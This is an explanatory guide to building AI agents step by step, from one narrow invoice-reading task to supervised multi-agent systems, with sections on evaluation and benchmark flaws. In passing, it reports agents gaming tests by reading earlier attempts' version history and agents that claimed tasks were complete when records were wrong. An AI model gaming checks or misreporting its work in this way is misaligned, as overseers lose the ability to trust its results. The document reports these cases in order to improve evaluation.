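# Building AI agents step by step, from one narrow task to supervised multi-agent workflows

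## Agents, workflows and multi-agent systems

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing its own actions, until it judges the task done or something stops it. Developers who build agents incrementally start with one narrow task and have a person check the results. They widen the task as the agent proves reliable, and join several agents into a larger system only if one agent is not enough.

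In any system that acts, mistakes can build up before a person checks the work, and the step-by-step method addresses this problem. A person can judge a chatbot's answer as soon as they read it, but an agent may take thirty steps before it reports to anyone, and each step affects the later ones. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned in January 2026 that mistakes in such a system can "propagate and compound".

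The running example is an invented office that handles 1,000 supplier invoices a week. An agent there misreads one digit of an order number, fetches the wrong purchase order, finds that the amounts disagree, and writes to the supplier to dispute the bill. The letter is courteous and its arithmetic is correct. Someone who read only the letter would let it go out, because the mistake happened three steps earlier.

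In an account that Anthropic published in March 2026, one of its engineers asked a single agent to build a program for making simple video games. The program looked about right when it opened, but the characters on the screen did not respond to input because the code connecting them to the running game was faulty. The engineer discovered the problem only by trying to play, and then had to search the code for the cause.

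### The parts of an agent and one turn of its loop

By itself, the model can only take in text and put out text. Tools are functions it can request, such as searching a database or sending an email. The context is the text the model uses to choose its next step: its instructions, the descriptions of its tools, the task, and a record of what has happened so far. The harness is the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory, permissions and limits.

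Developers divide these parts in different ways. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists the model, tools and instructions as the core components. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, splits the surrounding software into a harness that runs the loop and a scaffold that gives access to tools and memory. From here on, "harness" refers to both.

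The model keeps no memory between turns of the loop. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) explains that the harness therefore has to send Claude the past actions, tool descriptions and instructions at every turn, along with anything new.

In one turn at the invented office, the harness might send the model its instructions, the list of tools, the text of an invoice and the record so far. The model returns a short piece of structured text requesting a purchase order lookup, which has no effect on the office's systems until the harness acts on it. The harness checks that the request is well formed and that the agent has permission to read purchase orders, then runs the search and adds the order to the model's context. On the next turn, the model may request the delivery note, draft a query to the supplier, or finish.

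*AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle formally. At each step the agent observes its environment, retrieves relevant information from memory and proposes an action. A separate component validates the proposal before anything runs, and the result updates the environment and the memory. The natural place for control is between proposal and execution. Xu suggests that the check should depend on what the action could do, so reading a record needs little scrutiny, while a payment may need a person's confirmation.

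The loop also needs a way to end. OpenAI lists several: the model replies without requesting a tool, it calls a tool reserved for the final output, an error occurs, or the run reaches a maximum number of turns. A developer should set that maximum even for an agent that normally finishes by itself, because the agent otherwise relies on the model to judge when the task is done, and the model may judge wrongly or never stop.

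Words such as "judge", "plan" and "decide" are shorthand and don't imply that an agent has understanding or intent. As Reid and colleagues use the word, an agent "plans" when it produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

A trace is the recorded sequence of an agent's messages, tool calls and results. It differs from the context, which has limited room. When a task runs long, the harness may summarise or drop older text from the context, and that text is lost unless the system has stored it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes one solution, which is to store a log of everything that happened outside both the model's context and the harness, and only ever add to it. In the invoice case, a clerk would find the misread digit in the trace. But if the trace ends with the agent's message that it has filed an invoice, someone still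 has to check whether the invoice is in the accounts.

### Who decides the next step

The most useful way to distinguish systems built on language models is by who or what decides the next step. In a single model call, the model doesn't decide what happens next. The office's software sends it the text of an invoice with a request for the supplier, the date and the total. The model returns them, and a clerk or an ordinary program takes over.

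A workflow is a set of steps that together complete a job. In a fixed workflow, code written in advance decides the order of the steps. For example, one model call extracts the figures from an invoice, ordinary code compares them with the purchase order, and a second model call drafts a query if they differ. The model's output can affect which branch the code takes, but a programmer wrote all the branches.

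With one agent, the model chooses the steps. Given the same disputed invoice and suitable tools, it might search the office's email for an agreed price change, a step nobody had planned. That freedom is the reason to use an agent, but it also means its developers cannot list in advance everything it will do.

A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents, each with its own context, that exchange results to do one job. Often an orchestrator, which may be an agent or a program, divides the job, assigns each part to an agent called a subagent, and combines the results. Each subagent chooses its own steps. For a large disputed bill, one subagent could read the contract while another went through the delivery records. A subagent sees only its own context, so it won't have any information the orchestrator leaves out of the assignment unless it finds that information itself. Anthropic's *Multi-agent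 coordination patterns* (2026) describes five ways of arranging such agents, some of which have no central coordinator.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, did much to popularize the distinction between workflows and agents. It reserves "workflow" for systems in which predefined code directs the model and its tools, and "agent" for those in which the model directs its own process. OpenAI uses "workflow" more broadly, for any sequence of steps that meets a user's goal, so in its vocabulary an agent carries out a workflow. The programmer Simon Willison, in a blog post also titled *Building effective agents*, welcomed Anthropic's clear definition and complained that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their meaning.

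Even with the terms defined, some systems are hard to classify. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares a workflow to an assembly line, where the overall route is set but the worker at each station makes decisions. A fixed workflow can therefore contain agents. Schluntz and Zhang also listed as a workflow a pattern in which a central model breaks up the task as it goes and delegates the pieces, although this looks closer to an agent when judged by who decides.

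A feature introduced in Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) is harder to classify as either a workflow or an agent. It lets Claude write its own harness for the task at hand. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model writes a script that directs many subagents, and a separate program then runs it. Code controls the order of the steps while the job runs, but a model wrote that code a few minutes earlier. The practical question for someone responsible for the result is whether a person read the script before it ran.

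### The advice to start simple

*Building effective agents* is also the usual source for the advice behind the incremental method. Anthropic recommended finding the simplest solution possible and adding complexity only when needed, which might mean not building an agent at all. Schluntz and Zhang wrote that for many applications, a single model call with some retrieved documents and a few worked examples is usually enough. A fixed workflow suits a well-defined task that needs more than a single call, and an agent suits problems where nobody can predict the number of steps.

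Extra steps take time and money, and errors can compound when an agent has the freedom to choose its own actions. Ready-made frameworks can hide the text sent to the model, which makes faults harder to trace.

The text now online names models released after 2024, so Anthropic has revised it since. The central recommendation seems unchanged, because Willison quoted the same wording at the time.

This advice comes from practitioners and rests on Anthropic's work with "dozens of teams" and its own experience building agents. The post doesn't report how many projects succeeded or failed, or compare teams that began simply with teams that did not. The teams with simple designs may have done well because they had simpler problems, and the post offers no evidence to distinguish this explanation from the one Anthropic prefers.

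OpenAI reached much the same view in its guide, first published in April 2025. It reported that customers typically do better with an incremental approach and recommended getting the most out of a single agent before adding others. This evidence also comes from customer deployments, but the agreement between two competitors lends the advice some support, especially because both charge for model use and would earn more, at least in the short run, from elaborate systems. The advice also makes sense apart from customers' experience, because developers can tell which part caused a failure when a system has few parts.

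Anthropic's later guidance keeps the principle. *Common workflow patterns* repeats it, and *Building multi-agent systems* recommends adding complexity only when evidence supports it. The company had seen teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well. *Multi-agent coordination patterns* applies the same rule to teams that have already decided to use several agents.

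The recommended starting point has changed. In 2024 the advice was to start with a single model call, then move to fixed workflows, and then to agents. By March 2026 Anthropic was suggesting that developers first give the whole job to one agent, with the steps written into its instructions, and split it into a workflow only if the agent could not handle it reliably.

The two orders can conflict. In the invented office, the steps are mostly known (read the invoice, match it to a purchase order, send it for approval). There is still a good case for the older order there, because fixed code follows the same steps every time. Trying one agent first makes more sense when the steps vary from case to case.

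The later guidance also covers removing parts of a harness, which the 2024 post barely mentioned. A harness contains assumptions about what the model cannot do, and a new model can make them false. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work early as it approached its context limit, so they had the harness clear the context and restart from notes. When they ran the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour was gone and the resets served no purpose. Anthropic now advises developers to ask regularly what they can stop doing.

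Removing parts of a harness also takes care. The engineer behind the game-making experiment first cut the harness back drastically, then could not reproduce the earlier quality or tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time worked better.

### Longer tasks and the question of reliability

The starting point has changed because agents can now do more. Reid and colleagues describe a rapid improvement since late 2024, most visible in the length of the software tasks that agents complete without help. They treat software as something of an exception, because a program can test code automatically and errors surface quickly, which helps both in training a model and in correcting its work. Agents struggle more in law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the result. An invoice falls somewhere between the two. Software can check the arithmetic, but the parties may have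 agreed a surcharge in a phone call that left no record.

An agent that can complete longer tasks is not necessarily reliable. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, the ability to succeed under given conditions, from reliability, the ability to succeed consistently across repeated trials. A later run in Anthropic's March 2026 account shows how the two can differ. Claude Opus 4.6 built a music-production program in a browser, working coherently for over two hours without having the work split into small pieces, which its predecessor had needed. A separate checking agent then found that a user could not drag clips along the timeline, a basic operation in such programs. On its second pass, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. This was a single demonstration by the company that makes the model, so it is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur.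 But it shows that a long, coherent run can still produce a program with missing functions that the agent doing the work did not fix before handing it over.

A team first chooses a narrow task, builds one agent for it, and measures whether that agent succeeds repeatedly. It can then use the results to decide whether to widen the task and the agent's permissions. The team considers using several agents only later, because it needs a single agent's score for comparison. If several agents do better, the team has to connect them, work out how errors pass from one step to the next and which checks stop them, and test the whole system before supervising it in daily use.

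## Choosing a first narrow task and building one agent for it

In a good first task, a person can check the results and undo the mistakes. The task should come up often enough to measure, its inputs should stay within known limits, and someone should already do the work and be able to judge it. Few jobs meet all these conditions from start to finish, so it often makes sense to give the agent one stage and leave the rest as it is.

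Checking matters most, because a team that can't tell right results from wrong ones can't improve the agent or decide when to trust it. The check also has to be quick. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a team whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval. The team learns whether the agent was right only through later consequences, such as a financial loss or a delayed patient approval. By then the agent may have handled many more cases the same way.

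Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A clerk can retype a wrong date in a draft record, but a payment to the wrong account may never come back, and nobody can unsend an email to a customer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls made by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. That figure is weak reassurance for an accounts office, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, and financial transactions were among the riskiest groups.

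A task's frequency matters because errors have to occur before anyone can count them. If an agent gets one case in a hundred wrong, an office that gives it 1,000 cases a week will see about ten errors in the first week, while one that gives it ten cases a month will wait ten months, on average, to see one. Annual contract renewals are therefore a poor first task, even if an agent might handle them well. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reports a case study in which a system answering financial questions released an answer without expert review only where past evaluations justified it. As experts evaluated more cases, the share of new questions the system could answer alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with an error rate of around 1.20% among the released answers.

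"Deal with the accounts inbox" is a poor first task because the inbox might contain an invoice, a complaint, a solicitor's letter or a fraudster's request to change a bank account. No set of test cases can represent all of that. Invoices from existing suppliers are a better starting point because they contain roughly the same fields, even though their layouts vary. *READY or Not* (2026) sets out a method for deciding whether an agent is fit for use. The method starts from representative cases of one particular workflow, which a team can collect only if it knows roughly what will arrive.

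When someone already does the task, the team has past cases with answers, a cost and speed to compare against, and a person who can take over if the agent fails. A new service, such as scoring suppliers on how likely they are to go bankrupt, starts with none of these. It may still be worth building, but it makes a bad first project because nobody in the office can tell whether a score is good.

A task that meets all these conditions is likely to be dull and may not need an agent. It's better to find that out in the first week than after building a harness.

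### The invoice office

In the invented office with its 1,000 supplier invoices a week, the job has four stages.

| Stage | What happens | A typical mistake | How the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the fields | Copy the supplier, order number, date, line items, tax, total and bank account | One wrong digit in the order number | A clerk compares the entry with the page |
| Matching to a purchase order | Compare the invoice with what the office ordered and received | Pairing it with another order from the same supplier | The items or amounts disagree, or a second invoice arrives for the same order |
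| Resolving mismatches | Find out why the two differ and settle the difference | Disputing a price rise that a buyer agreed by phone | The supplier complains |
| Drafting the payment | Prepare the amount, account and date | Paying the same invoice twice | Someone notices before release, or the office tries to recover the money |

Reading the fields comes first because every later stage relies on it. *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents* (Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with coding agents at the communications company Infobip. Errors in early research and planning could compound in later phases, so the team concentrated human review at the start. This finding comes from practical experience, and the team had no metric for how well the workflow performed. Reading the fields also passes all the tests for a first task. A clerk can check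 an entry against the page in seconds and correct it before anyone acts on it, the office has plenty of cases, and its staff already do the work.

Resolving mismatches is probably a poor first task, even though it would make better use of an agent's freedom. The explanation for a mismatch could be in an email, a contract or someone's memory, and a clerk might have to repeat the whole inquiry to check the agent's answer.

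Published tests suggest that reading invoices is feasible but that some fields are much harder than others. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), a tool called LlamaExtractor got 94% of fields right overall and 91% for line items, the individual goods and charges. Bank account numbers seem harder still. The models tested in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) did significantly worse on the IBAN, the international form of account number, than on other fields, even when the invoices were clean. In *From Chaos to Automation* (2025), accuracy on the IBAN was 80%, and many of the errors came from confusing a zero with the letter O. Newer models may well do better, but an office should still measure each field separately, because a good average can hide frequent errors in the account number, which determines where the money goes.

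Ordinary code can catch some of these errors. The net amount plus tax should equal the total, allowing for rounding, and LlamaExtractor's output passed 93% of such consistency checks. An IBAN includes two check digits that expose almost any misread character. Neither check would catch a misread order number that matches another real order. Code can also compare the supplier on the order with the supplier on the invoice, but if both orders are from the same supplier, a clerk has to spot the mistake.

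A person releases payments because a wrong payment is the hardest mistake in the process to undo, and because anyone, including a fraudster, can send the office an invoice. If the agent eventually drafts payments, code should take the bank account from the office's own supplier record, not from the invoice, and a clerk with authority to pay should check each draft before releasing the payment. This check is also the last chance to stop a mistake from any earlier stage. A high score on reading fields doesn't justify removing it, because the agent can correctly read an invoice for money the office doesn't owe.

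### Building the agent

The team begins by mapping what the clerks actually do. TechTarget's *The AI pilot passed the test, but the workflow failed* argues that organisations often test an agent in tidy conditions before they have defined the work around it. It recommends deciding first what starts the work, which systems the agent touches, who owns its output and what happens when it gets stuck. Martin Bufi, a consultant at Info-Tech Research Group, says in TechTarget's *Agentic AI in practice* that people in the same team may each do a job differently, which makes the job very hard to automate. This advice is the opinion of trade journalists and a consultant, but it takes little effort to follow.

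At the invented office, someone could take a few weeks of invoices and write down the steps each one went through. The exceptions (credit notes, duplicates, part deliveries and invoices with no order number) deserve the most attention. For each type, the office decides whether the agent should try to handle it or pass it to a clerk.

The same invoices can serve as test cases, ideally before anyone builds the agent. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) recommends that developers of factory systems first define the tasks and test cases, then find out whether the chosen model can handle them, and divide a task among several agents only if it is too complex for one model. Many companies are less systematic. In a survey of 27 AI product companies for *AlphaEval* (2026), seven had no explicit criteria for evaluating their products,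 and 19 relied on developers to test them as a side task.

Next, the team writes the fixed rules in ordinary code. Requiring a second signature on invoices above a certain amount, or never paying the same invoice number twice, takes no judgment from a model. Code may also handle some of the reading well enough. In *From Chaos to Automation*, flexible text patterns performed as well as language models on addresses, emails and phone numbers. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service system in which code controls what evidence the model can use and where company policy sets limits. Replacing the underlying model changed the results of one diagnostic test by less than a percentage point, which suggests that much of the system's performance came from the parts around the model. However, this design gives the model less freedom to handle cases nobody planned for.

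For the fields that remain, the team tries one model call. It sends an invoice with instructions and a few worked examples, then compares the output with what the clerk originally entered. Sending the page as an image is a sensible default, since the models in *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* consistently did better with images than with text extracted from the same documents. The survey *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes developers judging each of these design choices by task outcomes, delay and cost. If one call reads the invoices well enough, the office should stop there, even though it won't have built an agent in the strict sense.

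Some errors happen because the model lacks information that tools can supply. For example, a smudged supplier name is easier to read with the supplier list at hand. If every invoice needs the same lookup, code can run it in advance and add the result to the model's context. Tools are more useful when only some invoices need them. At this stage, they should only read data.

The team adds a loop, which turns the system into an agent, only if nobody can say in advance which lookups an invoice will need. If the order number is illegible, for example, the agent might enlarge part of the scan, search the supplier's open orders, or look for the number on an attached delivery note, and what it finds determines where it looks next. *RecSys Factory* (2026), which describes an industrial system for building recommendation software, calls this principle "autonomy at decision points, not over pipelines".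 In that system, code runs the overall process, and a human operator decides when the model proposes overriding a setting.

Bufi disagrees with starting from one agent. He told TechTarget that in his experience a single agent has never solved a use case, and every working system had several. But he builds agents for complete workflows that draw on many business systems, while the task here is one stage of such a workflow. The two positions therefore conflict less than they appear to. His claim also comes from his own projects, without a comparison against a well-built single agent.

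### Running beside the human process

The office first runs the agent alongside the clerks, without acting on its output. The agent reads each live invoice, and the harness stores the result. The clerks enter the invoice as usual without seeing the agent's version, because it could influence theirs. Someone then compares the two versions and must check any differences against the invoice, since the clerk will sometimes be wrong.

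Medical researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode, and one of their cases shows why good results on past data aren't enough. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts a kidney obstruction in infants. In earlier testing it scored 0.90 on AUC, a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. When it ran on new patients, with its predictions hidden from clinicians, the score fell to 0.50. The researchers found that the new patients differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After they corrected for these differences, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data.

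That model was a medical classifier, not an agent, but an invoice agent could fail for the same reasons if suppliers change their layouts or the office buys a new scanner. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* explains that live data include the actual mix of cases and working conditions, which past data may not capture. Hiding the outputs also protects the people the work affects. In the British evaluation *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the system's findings, so the system could not bias their judgement or delay anyone's care.

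*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes a two-day industry trial in which developers used an agent on realistic robotics tasks. The agent didn't help them finish more tasks, work faster or produce software that functioned better. It did worst on the tasks most like those in the researchers' earlier tests, although they had expected it to do best on these. They think this is probably because the earlier tests had cleaner conditions, but the developers' inexperience with agents was also a major factor.

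*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends shadow running for high-risk uses of language models. It suggests a limited release, with stopping criteria set beforehand, where a model's output directly influences what users do. The invented office could decide, for instance, to halt the trial after one wrong bank account in a clerk-approved record.

Shadow running works well for reading fields, where the clerk and the agent start from the same page and produce entries that can be compared. It works less well for resolving mismatches, because an agent that isn't allowed to email the supplier never gets a reply and can't show how it would have handled one.

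Once measurements show that the agent's readings are reliable enough, clerks begin to receive them as drafts. They compare each draft side by side with its invoice, then accept, change or reject the draft. Their changes are worth keeping because each one provides a new test case with a correct answer.

At this point the office should judge the agent and the clerk together. *READY or Not* evaluates an agent along with the policy for when a person steps in, and counts the cost of that person's time. If a draft takes as long to check as the invoice took to type, the agent saves no time, however accurate it is. But the combination can also do better than either part alone. In an inventory experiment, *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people supported by both a conventional optimisation program and a language model got the best results, ahead of people using only the program and of the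 program and model running without a person. The model's place in the process affected the result, and the researchers caution that stronger models or better interfaces could narrow or reverse the gap between the arrangements they compared.

### What teams with deployed agents do

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed account of how teams build agents for real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full production and six running pilots. Their online survey, open from 28 July to 29 October 2025, received 306 valid responses. Their main results use only the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot. Only 111 respondents said what stage their system had reached, so the stage is unknown for most of the other 220.

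Every question was optional, so each result rests on even fewer answers. Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent could run at most ten steps before it needed input from its user, and 47% said at most four. The interviews partly support the common view that these limits reflect caution, but the question covered any user input, so it would also count an assistant that stops because it has answered and is waiting for the next request.

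In the interviews, 14 of the 20 teams (70%) used models without further training. Of the 31 respondents who answered the survey question on evaluation methods, 74% reported using human evaluation and 52% reported using a model as a judge. Pan and colleagues write that these teams depend primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could select every method they used, so the answers don't show which one they relied on most.

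The teams interviewed used practices close to the method above. Sixteen of the 20 had their agents follow a structure laid out in advance, and the one team that allowed unrestricted exploration did so only in an isolated test environment. Several released their agents to their own employees first, where mistakes would do less harm and experts were nearby. Six allowed their agents only to read data. One such agent investigates faults in running software and writes a report, and engineers then decide what to do.

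Pan and colleagues found their participants largely through their own professional networks, a summit on agents at Berkeley, an industry meetup, an online course and social media. The interviewed teams were mostly in the Americas. People who attend events about agents have probably heard the advice to keep designs simple, which could affect what they build and how they describe it. The researchers present their results as qualitative evidence, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

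Other surveys found partly similar results. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, based on 1,340 responses from late November and early December 2025, found that 59.8% used human review, 57% of organisations didn't fine-tune models, and 57.3% had agents in production. LangChain sells tools for building agents, and 63% of its respondents worked in technology. *AI Agents in Production 2025*, an August survey by Cleanlab, another vendor, found that only 95 of 1,837 respondents, or about 5%, had agents in production. A few months can't explain a gap that large. The two surveys must have reached very different people or counted very different things as agents in production, so neither figure should be used as an estimate for companies in general.

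Data from 2026 are scarcer. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, people verified 69% of agents' decisions at large enterprises, and about half of agent projects were still trials or pilots. Anthropic examined its own traffic from late 2025 and early 2026. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls, and 80% of calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. These figures don't rely on self-reports, but agents that make many calls count for more in them, and Anthropic can't see reviews that happen later in a customer's own system.

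Human checking is common, but that doesn't prove it is the best practice. Pan and colleagues' main results describe systems that reached users. Similar projects that failed may also have used short runs and human review, so without studying them we can't tell whether those methods helped. In the full survey, which includes prototypes and research systems, agents run for more steps than the deployed ones, and Pan and colleagues infer that teams restrict their agents as they approach deployment. But they didn't follow any prototype into use, and the prototypes with long runs may be different kinds of project. Many of the interviewed teams were using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 or OpenAI's o3, and a ten-step limit that made sense for those models may be too strict for a newer one.

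## Measuring whether an agent is reliable enough

An agent's test score predicts its performance in daily work only if the test cases resemble that work. Engineers call the kinds of cases a system handles in use, and the share of each, its operational profile. A test set should have roughly the same proportions. The invented office, with its 1,000 supplier invoices a week, can get close by drawing 200 invoices at random from several recent weeks, including a month end. Random drawing also stops the team from picking the invoices it thinks are typical.

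The mix of tasks can greatly affect an agent's average success rate. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 507 simulated business tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 68.62% of its attempts at retail tasks but 8.30% at car insurance tasks, so its overall average would mean little to a company that only sells insurance. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out that repeating the same tests cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

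A random sample will contain few rare cases, and some of those are the most expensive to get wrong. Suppose one invoice in 100 gives new bank details for a known supplier. A sample of 200 will contain about two of these, with a 13% chance of containing none. The office should collect more, perhaps 50 from older files, and report their score separately. If the agent gets 194 of the 200 random invoices right and 30 of the 50 with new bank details, its scores are 97% and 60%. A combined score of 89.6% would understate its accuracy in an ordinary week and overstate its accuracy on the dangerous cases.

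Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from January 2026, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is enough early on, when most changes to an agent have large and obvious effects. But because the tasks were chosen from failures, the score doesn't measure how often the agent fails in ordinary use. To estimate that, a team also needs a set of tasks representative of ordinary use.

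The test set should also include cases where the agent should not take the action being tested. When Anthropic tested web search in its Claude app, it included both questions the model should look up and questions it should answer from what it already knew, because testing only the first kind could produce a model that searches for almost everything. Similarly, an invoice agent tested only on illegible order numbers could get a perfect score by sending every invoice to a clerk.

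The team needs to keep some cases unseen while it builds the agent. Developers read the failures and adjust the instructions, and after a few rounds the instructions may work better on those invoices than on new ones. The office can set aside part of its sample and test the agent on it only rarely. Once the team has changed the agent in response to one of the reserved invoices, it should move that invoice to the development cases and replace it with a new one. Worked examples in the agent's instructions also need to come from outside the test set.

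Earlier test runs can also leak answers. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by looking through the version history from previous attempts. Each attempt should therefore start from a clean copy of the environment.

### Deciding what counts as correct

The team should define success before it runs anything, because it is easy to excuse a plausible answer after reading it. Anthropic suggests that a task is clear enough when two experts would independently reach the same verdict. Two office clerks, for example, might disagree about whether "Smith & Sons" matches "Smith and Sons Ltd", or which date to enter when an invoice shows two. Anthropic also recommends writing a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes every check, to prove the task is possible.

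From here on, an invoice counts as correct only if every field is right. If each invoice has seven fields and errors are independent, an agent that gets 99% of fields right will still make at least one mistake on about one invoice in fifteen.

A grader, which may be a test, a model or a person, then compares the agent's work with the definition. It can examine the final state the agent's actions produced or the steps the agent took to get there. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses the final state to grade agents on simulated customer service. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model, follows a written policy and uses tools to change records. At the end, the grader compares the database with the state it should be in.

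Li and colleagues extend this to unwanted changes. A task passes only if every check succeeds, so an agent that refunds the right order but also alters someone else's record fails. On average across 14 models, about 10% of failures came from agents that made a change successfully but left the records in the wrong state. Some of these agents reported that the work was complete, so a grader that read only the final message would have passed them.

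Grading the path usually means comparing the agent's tool calls with an expected sequence. Anthropic found this too rigid, since agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers hadn't thought of. Comparing only the tool names can also miss important differences, because two runs can call the same tools in the same order but act on different records. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran identical requests repeatedly and measured how similar the runs were on a scale up to 1. Agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but only 0.69 for the arguments they gave those tools, such as which record to open.

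However, checking only the final state can miss errors the agent made along the way. An agent could enter the right order number after reading files it had no permission to open, or reach the correct refund without checking the customer's identity. A sensible compromise is to grade the result by its final state and search the trace for a short list of forbidden or required actions. Some cases are still hard to grade. In a successor to Yao and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's booking policy and failed the task as written, although Anthropic considered its solution better for the customer, a judgment the airline might not share.

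Code is the best grader for anything with an exact answer because it is fast, cheap and consistent, though it can be too literal. A model can grade freer work, such as whether a letter to a supplier describes the mismatch accurately, but its verdicts may vary between runs. People are slow and expensive, and they sometimes disagree, but their judgement is the standard that the other two are meant to match. Anthropic recommends using code wherever possible, models where the task requires them, and people mainly to check the other graders. It also advises giving a model grader one question at a time and letting it answer "Unknown" when it lacks enough information.

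### Checking a model grader against people

Before the office trusts a model to grade letters, it can ask two clerks to grade a sample independently, without seeing the model's verdicts. If the clerks often disagree, the criteria are too vague for any model to apply reliably. Once the clerks have resolved their disagreements, the office compares the model's verdicts with theirs.

A single agreement figure can be misleading. Suppose the clerks accept 80 of 100 letters and reject 20. The model grader accepts 78 of the good letters and eight of the bad ones, so it agrees with the clerks on 90 letters. But it has accepted 40% of the bad letters, which it is there to catch. The team should calculate two error rates, one for good work rejected and one for bad work accepted. The sample needs enough bad examples to measure the second rate, so the team may have to write some.

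An audit by Li and colleagues shows why the separate rates matter. They used two language models to judge whether 19,390 replies from simulated customers were grounded in the facts of each task. Two people who reviewed 120 of those replies strongly supported the "grounded" verdicts but confirmed the "ungrounded" ones much less often. Counting ungrounded replies from the models' verdicts alone would probably have produced too high a total.

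If the team rewrites the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes, it should repeat the comparison on letters that neither the team nor the grader has used before. The team should also run another comparison if it changes the underlying model.

### When the test is wrong

A low score may come from faults in the test rather than the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results. A researcher at Anthropic found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some results varied randomly and so couldn't be reproduced exactly. With these faults corrected and a less restrictive harness, the same model scored 95%. Anthropic doesn't report the two effects separately, so part of the gain may have come from the harness.

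OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that developers had used for about 18 months to compare coding agents. Each problem gives the agent a bug report from a real open-source program, and hidden tests then check its fix. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

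In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were so narrow that they could reject correct repairs. One set of tests required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that nobody asked for. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a change that repaired three.

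The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited. The 82 flawed ones make up about 16% of the full set, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The unaudited problems probably contain fewer tests that reject correct work, since o3 passed them consistently, but they could contain tests that accept bad work. OpenAI also had an interest in explaining why its models were failing, although it published examples that readers can check.

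The same audit found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their original fixes, which had been public for years. An office's own invoices are less likely to be in a model's training data, which is another reason to prefer a private test set to a published benchmark.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated these and judged 200 broken, with a researcher making the final decisions. Software engineers, working five to a task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests, unlike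 the narrow ones, were too lenient and passed incomplete repairs. The engineers identified this as the main problem in 9.4% of the 731 tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review, so the agents may have been worse at noticing tests that were too easy.

The invoice office can make the same mistake more easily, because its answer key consists of what clerks typed. If 2% of those entries are wrong, a perfect agent would score 98%. Someone should check each apparent failure against the original invoice, as in the shadow run, and also check a random sample of the passes. Checking only the failures can raise the agent's score but never lower it, and would miss any invoice that the clerk and the agent misread in the same way.

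### What 194 out of 200 shows

Suppose the agent gets 194 of the 200 random invoices right after these corrections. That is 97%, but another 200 invoices would probably have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. The Wilson interval is a good choice for rates close to 100%, and here it runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. For an office with 1,000 invoices a week, the best estimate is 30 wrong invoices a week, with an interval of 14 to 64.

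A perfect score also doesn't prove that an agent never fails. If an agent fails on 1% of invoices, the chance that it gets through 300 independent ones without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 successes in a row rule out failure rates much above 1% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. A simpler formula for the margin of error gives zero when there are no failures, but Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't establish a true failure rate of zero.

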